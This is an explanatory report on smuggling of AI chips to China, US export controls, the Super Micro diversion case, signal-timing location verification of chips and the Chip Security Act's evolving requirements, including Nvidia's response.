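# Location verification of AI chips and the US Chip Security Act

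## Why does the US want to know where exported AI chips are?

Location verification is any method that lets an outside party check where an AI chip physically is. An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator or data-centre GPU, is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. The largest data centres hold tens of thousands of these chips. The United States forbids the sale of the most capable AI chips to China without a licence, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there, typically by importing them legally into a third country and then sending them on. Neither the seller nor the US government can reliably detect this smuggling, and location verification is a proposed way to do so. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require it for exported chips.

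### The export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on AI chips. It issued the first broad ones on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An exporter who wants to send a restricted chip to China must first apply to BIS for a licence, and for years BIS presumed it would refuse. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the 2023 revision changed the performance thresholds and added measures against circumvention, including a licence requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore has therefore needed a licence since November 2023, as BIS repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License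 Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Since then BIS has loosened some rules and tightened others. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and it now reviews those applications case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply and that it has vetted the customer. In November 2026 BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that restricts chip sales to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Morrison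 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Before the rule took effect on 19 November, a seller could generally ship to a Malaysian buyer without asking BIS, provided the buyer had no parent company in China or another embargoed country. Much of the smuggling described below began with such a sale.

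### From the designer to the end user

Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. It can happen at many points between Nvidia and the end user. Nvidia designs its chips but has them made outside the United States, so American customs officers may never handle them. Some end users buy directly from Nvidia, but more often the chips go to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and then perhaps to a distributor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only three major distributors. These rarely sell to end users themselves and instead work through resellers around the world, most of them small firms. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), points out that each of these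 transactions is an opportunity for smuggling.

Smugglers commonly use shell companies. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* how a firm in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

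The seller often cannot see any of this, and the law does not require it to check very much. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does with the goods only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald add that BIS interprets "knowledge" fairly strictly. Warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and a company may not deliberately keep itself ignorant. Whether Nvidia has met this standard is disputed. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in its vetting of customers, according to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. A reseller who diverts the chips is also liable, wherever it is based, but American investigators cannot easily obtain a small foreign firm's records without the help of its government.

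### How many chips have reached China?

Tavenner cites "one estimate", without naming it, that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The best match is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI, which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk has an estimate of 452,000, but that figure is in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. ChinaTalk's estimate of actual chips is 378,000. Epoch AI's median is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is higher than its chip count because many of the smuggled chips were newer and faster than the H100. That would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

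Epoch AI reached these numbers by combining two estimates, with more weight on the first. For the first, it added up every diversion alleged in an indictment or a press investigation, about 157,000 chips, then adjusted the total down for false or overstated allegations and up for undetected schemes. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each plausibly sells in a year (from about 200 to 12,000). Reporters could find these vendors and talk to them because selling the chips is legal inside China. After Epoch AI added a margin for buyers who don't use a vendor, the second estimate had a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

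The agreement is encouraging, but there are reasons for caution. The export-side estimate depends on the share of smuggling that has been discovered, which Epoch AI puts at 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have found 80% of the diverted chips, the undiscovered ones amount to a quarter of the known total; if they have found 10%, the undiscovered ones amount to nine times that total. Two cases, Super Micro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, also account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 known chips. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from a shortfall: the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at its sites. The published estimates are also not independent of each other. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) had put the 2024 total at around 140,000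 chips, using press reports and listings on Chinese online marketplaces. ChinaTalk built on that estimate, and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers from the same source.

Customs records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics seldom match exactly, but this gap is very large, and the smuggling cases make this route a likely place to find one.

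*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for C4ADS, a Washington research group that works from public records, traces three routes for the trade estimated above. First, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into larger contracts and supplied by companies without the proper credentials. Second, trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Third, Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, has a complex ownership structure, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. The chips counted on the first two routes are worth about $15 million, far less than the estimates above. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade, since they include only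 chips mentioned in public documents.

### The Super Micro case

CSET's Feldgoise says more than ten smuggling schemes are known from indictments and journalism. The largest to reach a US court became public in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian server builder: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The following account is the prosecution's, from the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

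Between 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction. Many were assembled in the United States. They went first to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for the journey to China. False papers named Company-1 as the end user. Prosecutors say that most of the $2.5 billion worth went on to China, but they give particular dates only for $510 million worth, diverted within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

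To hide that the servers were gone, the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Replicas were in place when Super Micro's compliance staff audited Company-1 in August 2025, and some of the same ones were there again when a Commerce Department officer inspected the purchases that December. Before the December inspection, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and putting them on the replicas. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

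Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when the indictment appeared. Super Micro is not a defendant. Prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, over forged export documents, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

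The replicas resembled an earlier trick. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that smugglers who got notice of an inspection were copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and sticking them on other machines. Allen repeated this finding to a House committee in 2025, in *Written Testimony*. A year after the report, smugglers were still forging stickers. If the dates in the indictment are right, the servers from the spring of 2025 had been gone for about seven months when the government's inspector arrived.

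### Why existing enforcement falls short

BIS finds diversion through licensing and trade data, intelligence, industry tips, confessions by companies, and visits to foreign buyers ("end-use checks"). These methods do catch smugglers, as the indictments show. But Avellar and Grunewald describe an agency with a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would make up the shortfall. They would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports because the inspections take so much labour. Checking documents takes less labour, but smugglers can forge them.

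Even with more inspectors, BIS's records would not show which chips a buyer holds today, because the general record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory. The records show only what exporters have shipped to the buyer over time, so an inspector may arrive at a data centre without a list of the chips that should be there.

Interference by senior officials may also have weakened enforcement. CBS News reported in December 2026 that dozens of Commerce investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had nearly stopped in 2025. According to the report, quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. These allegations come from insiders and former officials. If they are accurate,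 a better way of locating chips would have given investigators more leads but would not have stopped the interference.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, which quotes the report, they did so only for selected shipments already under investigation, and they need either a warrant or the company's consent. Nvidia said that it doesn't put secret trackers in its products. A hidden tracker can show where a suspicious shipment goes, but it doesn't help with shipments that nobody suspects, and it stops being useful once someone unpacks the server and leaves the tracker behind.

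### Ways of checking a chip's location

Several other methods could cover more chips. An inspector can visit the data centre. After the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the inspector test whether the machines work, and ideally have a running chip prove its identity cryptographically, instead of reading labels. BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate for inspection, which is too little time to bring them back secretly from China. An auditor could check by video, using fixed cameras or directing an employee who carries a camera through the server room, though AI can now fake a live feed. Inventory software can keep a running record of which chips an operator has and where.

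The remaining methods work out a chip's location from signals. Satellite positioning signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. Other methods estimate where a chip is from the networks it connects to. Signal timing, also called delay-based or ping-based location verification, measures how long a chip's signed reply takes to come back to a trusted server and uses that time to calculate the farthest the chip could be from the server.

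## How can a chip prove roughly where it is?

Signal timing works because a chip cannot answer a distant server faster than a signal can travel there and back. Computer scientists had mostly used the idea to check where cloud companies keep their customers' data. In their 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, worked out how it could apply to exported AI chips. Later proposals build on that paper.

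### Why timing and not GPS?

IAPS advised against relying on satellite positioning or network clues alone, although both are more precise than timing. Satellite positioning can locate a receiver to within about 3 metres in good conditions, but the civilian signal is unencrypted, and researchers have built a device that fakes it for about $200. Receivers that resist fake signals need extra parts, such as several antennas, which probably would not fit on an AI chip. Network clues, which include a machine's internet address and nearby Wi-Fi routers or mobile masts, can locate the machine to within 50 to 500 metres. However, the owner can falsify them, for instance by sending traffic through a machine in another country. In one demonstration, falsifying network clues cost less than $120.

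Timing gives a position to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the number of nearby servers. That is often enough for export controls, where the main question is which country a chip is in. Brass and Aarne thought it was too early to rely on timing to find a chip that could be anywhere and that its owner was hiding. But they thought timing was good enough to confirm that a chip is outside China, and they recommended adding timing-based verification to chips for that purpose as soon as possible.

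They estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They assumed it would need at most a few dozen servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the same range that Avellar and Grunewald give. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case.

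### The exchange between server and chip

The method needs trusted servers at known places, called landmark servers, and a chip that can prove its identity. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. A chip's signed proof of its identity or state is called attestation. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have the keys for attestation, so according to AI Frontiers they would need only a firmware update to take part.

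O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe an exchange that works roughly like this:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
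4. The server converts the round-trip time into the farthest distance the chip could be from it. On a map, this is a circle around the server.
5. Other landmark servers do the same. The chip must be somewhere inside all of the circles.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing a reply in advance and storing it on a computer near the server. The signature prevents another chip from answering. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip to Shanghai and leaves an ordinary computer in Osaka to answer for it. The computer in Osaka doesn't have the key, so it has to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature, which adds to the response time the server measures.

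Most AI chips cannot carry out this exchange alone. The ordinary processor in the chip's server has to pass the messages along, and the owner has to let them through the firewall. An unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends that each landmark server take about 20 measurements in a row and keep the shortest, because congestion can only make a reply slower. It also recommends repeating the check over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious.

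### From time to distance

The calculation in the fourth step is

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The processing time is how long the chip takes to sign the number. Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. If the server doesn't know the processing time, it can safely use zero, which only makes the circle bigger. Subtracting too much could wrongly exclude the chip's real location, because each extra millisecond shrinks the circle's radius by 100 km or more.

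Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, which most long-distance internet cables use. In a vacuum it travels about 300 km per millisecond, and no signal can go faster.

For example, a landmark server in Singapore could check a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, excluding processing time, the chip is at most 600 km away by fibre, or 900 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or in mainland China. If the round trip takes 40 milliseconds, the limits are 4,000 km and 6,000 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the chip could be there, but it could also be in Malaysia on a slow connection.

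Slow connections are common because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a route from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich and Stockholm again, covering 11,050 km instead of about 7,500 km. Some delays have almost nothing to do with distance. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

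An owner can also delay a reply on purpose, but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply therefore rules out distant locations, while a slow one is only a reason to look further. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators "assume the worst" when they cannot rule out a forbidden location. Each landmark server would have a cut-off time for replies. For a server in Singapore and a chip that must not be in Hainan, the cut-off would be about 20 milliseconds if the signal travels by fibre, or 13 if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

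### Which speed limit to use

Nobody can beat the absolute limit, but many legitimate chips would fail to meet it. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS guessed that this might happen in more than half of cases. The fibre limit would let more legitimate chips pass. A smuggler could beat it only with a faster medium, such as a laser link through satellites, and the time lost switching to and from the satellite link might cancel the gain.

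The unsigned plan proposes a tighter limit based on measurements. Landmark servers would time signals to one another and work out how far ordinary traffic gets in a given time, using a curve that covers about 95% of the measurements. This makes the circles smaller and clears more chips that are where their owners say they are, but it also gives smugglers a way to cheat. They could rent "dark fibre", a private line through unused cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. A chip's replies would then arrive sooner than the curve predicts, making the chip seem closer than it is. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a smuggler with thousands of chips could afford. Dark fibre does not defeat the 200 km limit, because light travels no faster in a private cable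 than in a public one.

The method has little room for error in places like Gdansk. To show that a chip there is not in Kaliningrad, a landmark server in Gdansk would need a reply within about 1 millisecond, compared with 20 milliseconds in the Singapore example. Places near forbidden territory therefore need many more landmark servers, each very close to the data centres it checks.

A hacker who controls one of the servers could make it report times that are too short, so that a chip seems closer to the server than it is. In one study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmark servers could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Servers inside China would be especially exposed, but a system that only has to confirm that chips are outside China doesn't need servers there.

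### What have people measured?

IAPS illustrated the method with imaginary chips and real ping times between data centres. In the first case, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. Brass and Aarne concluded that it was implausible for the chip to be in China. North Korea was theoretically possible, but they thought its internet connections were too poor for such a fast reply. In the second case, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 4,848 km. The chip could then be in China, which would give an investigator a reason to ask questions.

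The first result depends on using the fibre limit. At the absolute limit, the circle around Osaka would have a radius of about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai, so the test could not rule out Shanghai for the chip that is really in Tokyo. A landmark server in Tokyo, which the example deliberately leaves out, would probably solve the problem.

Avellar and Grunewald also mention a successful "rudimentary" prototype of the method on an AI chip, Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud service as landmarks, so a working system might not need servers of its own. Neither source names the builder or gives measurements. The prototype is evidence that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but it provides little evidence of how precisely the exchange can locate one. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the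 bill, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). Nvidia has since built software that uses the delay to its own servers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests a way for cloud customers to check where a rented chip is without trusting the cloud company. In the first test, the chip was supposed to be in Sofia. Thirty reference points responded, and the smallest circle bounding the chip's location had a radius of 3,168 km. This was enough to reject nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

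Alpay and Alpay did much better with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. For a rented B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, 169 devices returned a time, one of which they discarded as physically impossible. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the cloud company had named, and ruled out all 11 false locations. The closest device had a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds, which corresponds to 79 km. For an older chip, a V100, the nearest device was farther away, and the result was accurate only to within 270 km. An accuracy of 50 miles is therefore realistic near landmark servers, but not everywhere.

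These tests timed ordinary network packets, which the host machine answered without involving the AI chip. They show how precisely timing can locate a machine on the real internet, but not that the chip was in that machine. Alpay and Alpay argue that their certificate solves this problem because it also contains a "fingerprint" of the chip, based on tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory. But they measured the fingerprint separately from the network delay, so a dishonest cloud company could in principle have one machine answer the packets in Sofia while a chip somewhere else produced the fingerprint.

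### If someone copies the key

The signed exchange avoids this problem only if nobody else has the chip's private key. If the owner can copy the key to a device in Malaysia, that device can answer the landmark servers while the real chip works in China. O'Gara and colleagues therefore say the method will work only if owners cannot read the keys.

Extracting a key from a current chip is hard but may be possible. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. However, Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the security features that protect the key to withstand advanced physical attacks. They suggest that an attacker might extract it with laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. Since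 every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each one.

One remedy is better physical protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-resistant device that would make location checks "much more trustworthy" than with existing hardware. The device could also measure the delay itself and report only that it is in an allowed area, so the owner would not have to reveal even a rough location. Chips already in use would not benefit, because the protection has to be built into the hardware.

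### If the chip stays offline

A smuggler can avoid all this laboratory work by never letting the chip contact a landmark server, and the chip can still train AI models. Honest owners' chips sometimes fail to respond too. As Avellar and Grunewald note, a chip cannot answer while it is in transit or in a warehouse, and some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security.

A verifier can learn more from a chip's silence if there is a chip registry, a record of each chip's identity, owner and declared location, because it then knows which chips should respond. A few chips will always stop responding because they break. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips per year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. If hundreds of chips from one buyer went silent in the same month, breakdowns would be an unlikely cause. The unsigned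 plan would also require owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service.

A registry also makes it harder to fake a location. IAPS expects that a smuggler would need chips registered within a few hundred kilometres of their true location, because a larger deception would be hard to keep consistent. IAPS also discusses chips that slow down or stop working when they cannot verify their location. This would discourage owners from keeping chips offline, but it would also slow or disable honest owners' chips whenever the system made a mistake. The unsigned plan would allow this only after thorough testing.

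### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel propose to identify chips without a stored key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, and their program turns these into a fingerprint. The program makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. A number called a seed sets which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so an owner cannot reuse an old one. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and a landmark server would later send one of those seeds and compare the chip's fingerprint with the recorded one.

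The program was tested on 24 rented H200 chips, with ten runs for each of two seeds on every chip, or 480 runs in all. Eight of every ten runs served as the manufacturer's record and the other two as later checks. The program matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip. Using the better match from two runs, it identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

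Twenty-four chips is a very small sample for a system that might have to cover millions, and Tee and Happel expect that covering more chips would require more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet tested whether a fingerprint stays the same after a chip is moved or restarted, or at different temperatures. Registering enough seeds for one check a day over five years, with eight runs per seed as in the experiment, would occupy each chip for almost 12 hours before it was sold.

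The bigger problem is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the few milliseconds the signal spends travelling. If an owner made the program just 1% faster, for instance by overclocking the chip, the reply would arrive 29 milliseconds sooner. That would hide an extra 2,900 km of fibre, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel acknowledge that a faster run would give the owner room to move the chip. Timing a signed reply and checking the fingerprint separately would not help if the key had leaked, because a device in Malaysia could sign the reply while the chip in China supplied the fingerprint.

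## What would the Chip Security Act require, and how has Nvidia responded?

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips come with some way to detect diversion. The original text of May 2025 required location verification. A revised text from June 2026 would also accept other methods, such as on-site audits. Congressional leaders have agreed to put the bill into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, but as of 4 December 2026 they had not released the final text. In 2025, Nvidia spoke out against built-in controls on its chips. It now requires some of its foreign customers to run software that can track the chips.

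### The 2025 text

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447, with seven original cosponsors from both parties, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist. The two bills are nearly identical; the copy of H.R. 3447 in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, lacks only the role that the Senate bill gives the Secretary of Defense in later studies.

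Both bills cover chips in 3A090, BIS's export category for advanced AI chips, and the computers that contain them. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require every such product to have "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would come under the rule only when it next moved or changed hands. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, but it would have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law.

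The bill would also require exporters with a licence or other authorisation to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it. Tampering would include attempts to fake a chip's location. The bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to check the location and owner of exported chips itself and to keep a chip registry.

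Under the 2025 text, Commerce would also have a year to study additional mechanisms and, if it found any appropriate, another two years to require them. The study had to cover protection against tampering, "workload verification" (checking what a chip is being used to compute), and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Such modification could include switching a smuggled chip off remotely, so the fear that the bill might lead to a kill switch had some basis in its wording.

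### The revised text

Huizenga's bill had changed a good deal by the time it reached a vote. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text dated 15 July 2025, extended the deadline from 180 days to one year and listed several ways to comply. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the mechanisms in the committee's version as potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a detailed version as an amendment to the House's defence bill, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lists four kinds of mechanism:

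- regular audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular statements from a company that all its chips are accounted for;
- signal timing with a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted.

The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are not cryptographically signed by a chip. They are meant mainly for companies headquartered in the US, which would have to keep continuous control over how the chips are operated, repaired and disposed of. Commerce would choose among the four options and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from a large American cloud company in Germany but require signal timing for a small reseller's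 customers in Malaysia.

The mechanism also now only has to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", not where the chip is. These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia, and any others that Commerce adds. Signal timing suits this narrower purpose because it is better at ruling out China than at finding a chip. But because the law allows a choice of methods, it might not lead to any signal timing at all. If Commerce settled for audits, their effectiveness would depend heavily on how auditors carried them out, as the replicas in the Super Micro case suggest.

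Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms it recommends, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finalize them. The rules would need to go only as far as those recommendations, so Commerce could keep the requirements minimal by recommending little. This discretion matters more because CBS News has reported allegations that Commerce's leaders impeded investigations into chip smuggling.

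The U.S. House amendment let Commerce choose whether to impose a reporting duty, but allowed it to do so in more situations. Under the 2025 text, an exporter had to report only once it had credible information that something was wrong. Under the amendment, Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, so a chip that stopped responding could trigger a report. Commerce could also demand information for the chip registry from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips, whereas the 2025 text allowed this only for companies with a licence or other authorisation.

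Several provisions limit how Commerce could interpret the law. Under the best known, nothing in the law directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing makes it stop working outside a permitted area. Commerce therefore could not cite this law as an order to require either one. The clause is not a ban, however, because the same list of provisions leaves Commerce's powers under other export laws untouched. The amendment also drops workload verification and the modification of smuggled chips from the list of things to study, although Commerce could still examine "any other method" it considers appropriate.

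Another provision states that the law does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical hardware changes. Signal timing could still use the keys already in Nvidia's chips, but the law would not compel Nvidia to better protect those keys against theft. The amendment also exempts chips inside the United States, chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and companies that manufacture chips to someone else's design.

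The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to cost the government about $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mostly to pay ten more staff at BIS. The estimate does not show what the mechanisms would cost Nvidia or its customers because, under its accounting rules, the office does not treat a new condition on an export licence as a mandate on business. The only cost to businesses that the office counted was that of supplying information to Commerce.

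### Into the defence bill

In July 2026, the Chip Security Act and two related bills were set to be added to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027, according to *Tech* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, while a bill on its own can wait years for a vote. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the related bills, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similar products to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. China's government condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

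The White House was a more serious obstacle. By August, Semafor was reporting that it opposed the three bills, although in March the sponsors had presented the Chip Security Act as a way to carry out President Trump's policy. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga says that the Act supports the administration's AI Action Plan and benefited from the administration's technical help. Three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, wrote to the House leadership in August asking it to include the three bills in the final defence bill.

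Cotton's bill had gone to the Senate Banking Committee in 2025, so the support of the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mattered. He first signalled support for the measures on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and expected the final text within days.

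Until that text appears, it is unclear which version of the Chip Security Act the NDAA will contain. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which sounds like the flexible version. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, described a stricter law that a warehouse audit would not satisfy, in which every exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

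The bill could also still be dropped from the NDAA. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, passed the Senate in 2025 as part of the previous NDAA. Negotiators dropped it from the final version after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare.

### How Nvidia's position has moved

In May 2025, around the time Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bills, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted.

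On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to access it. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, for sale to China under the export controls. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia therefore had to assure Beijing that its chips contained no hidden controls while members of Congress were proposing to add tracking functions.

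A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued that hidden controls would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. He compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access, which the US promoted in the 1990s and abandoned after researchers found flaws in it. Reber did not object to optional tracking software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone, which he distinguished from hardware backdoors.

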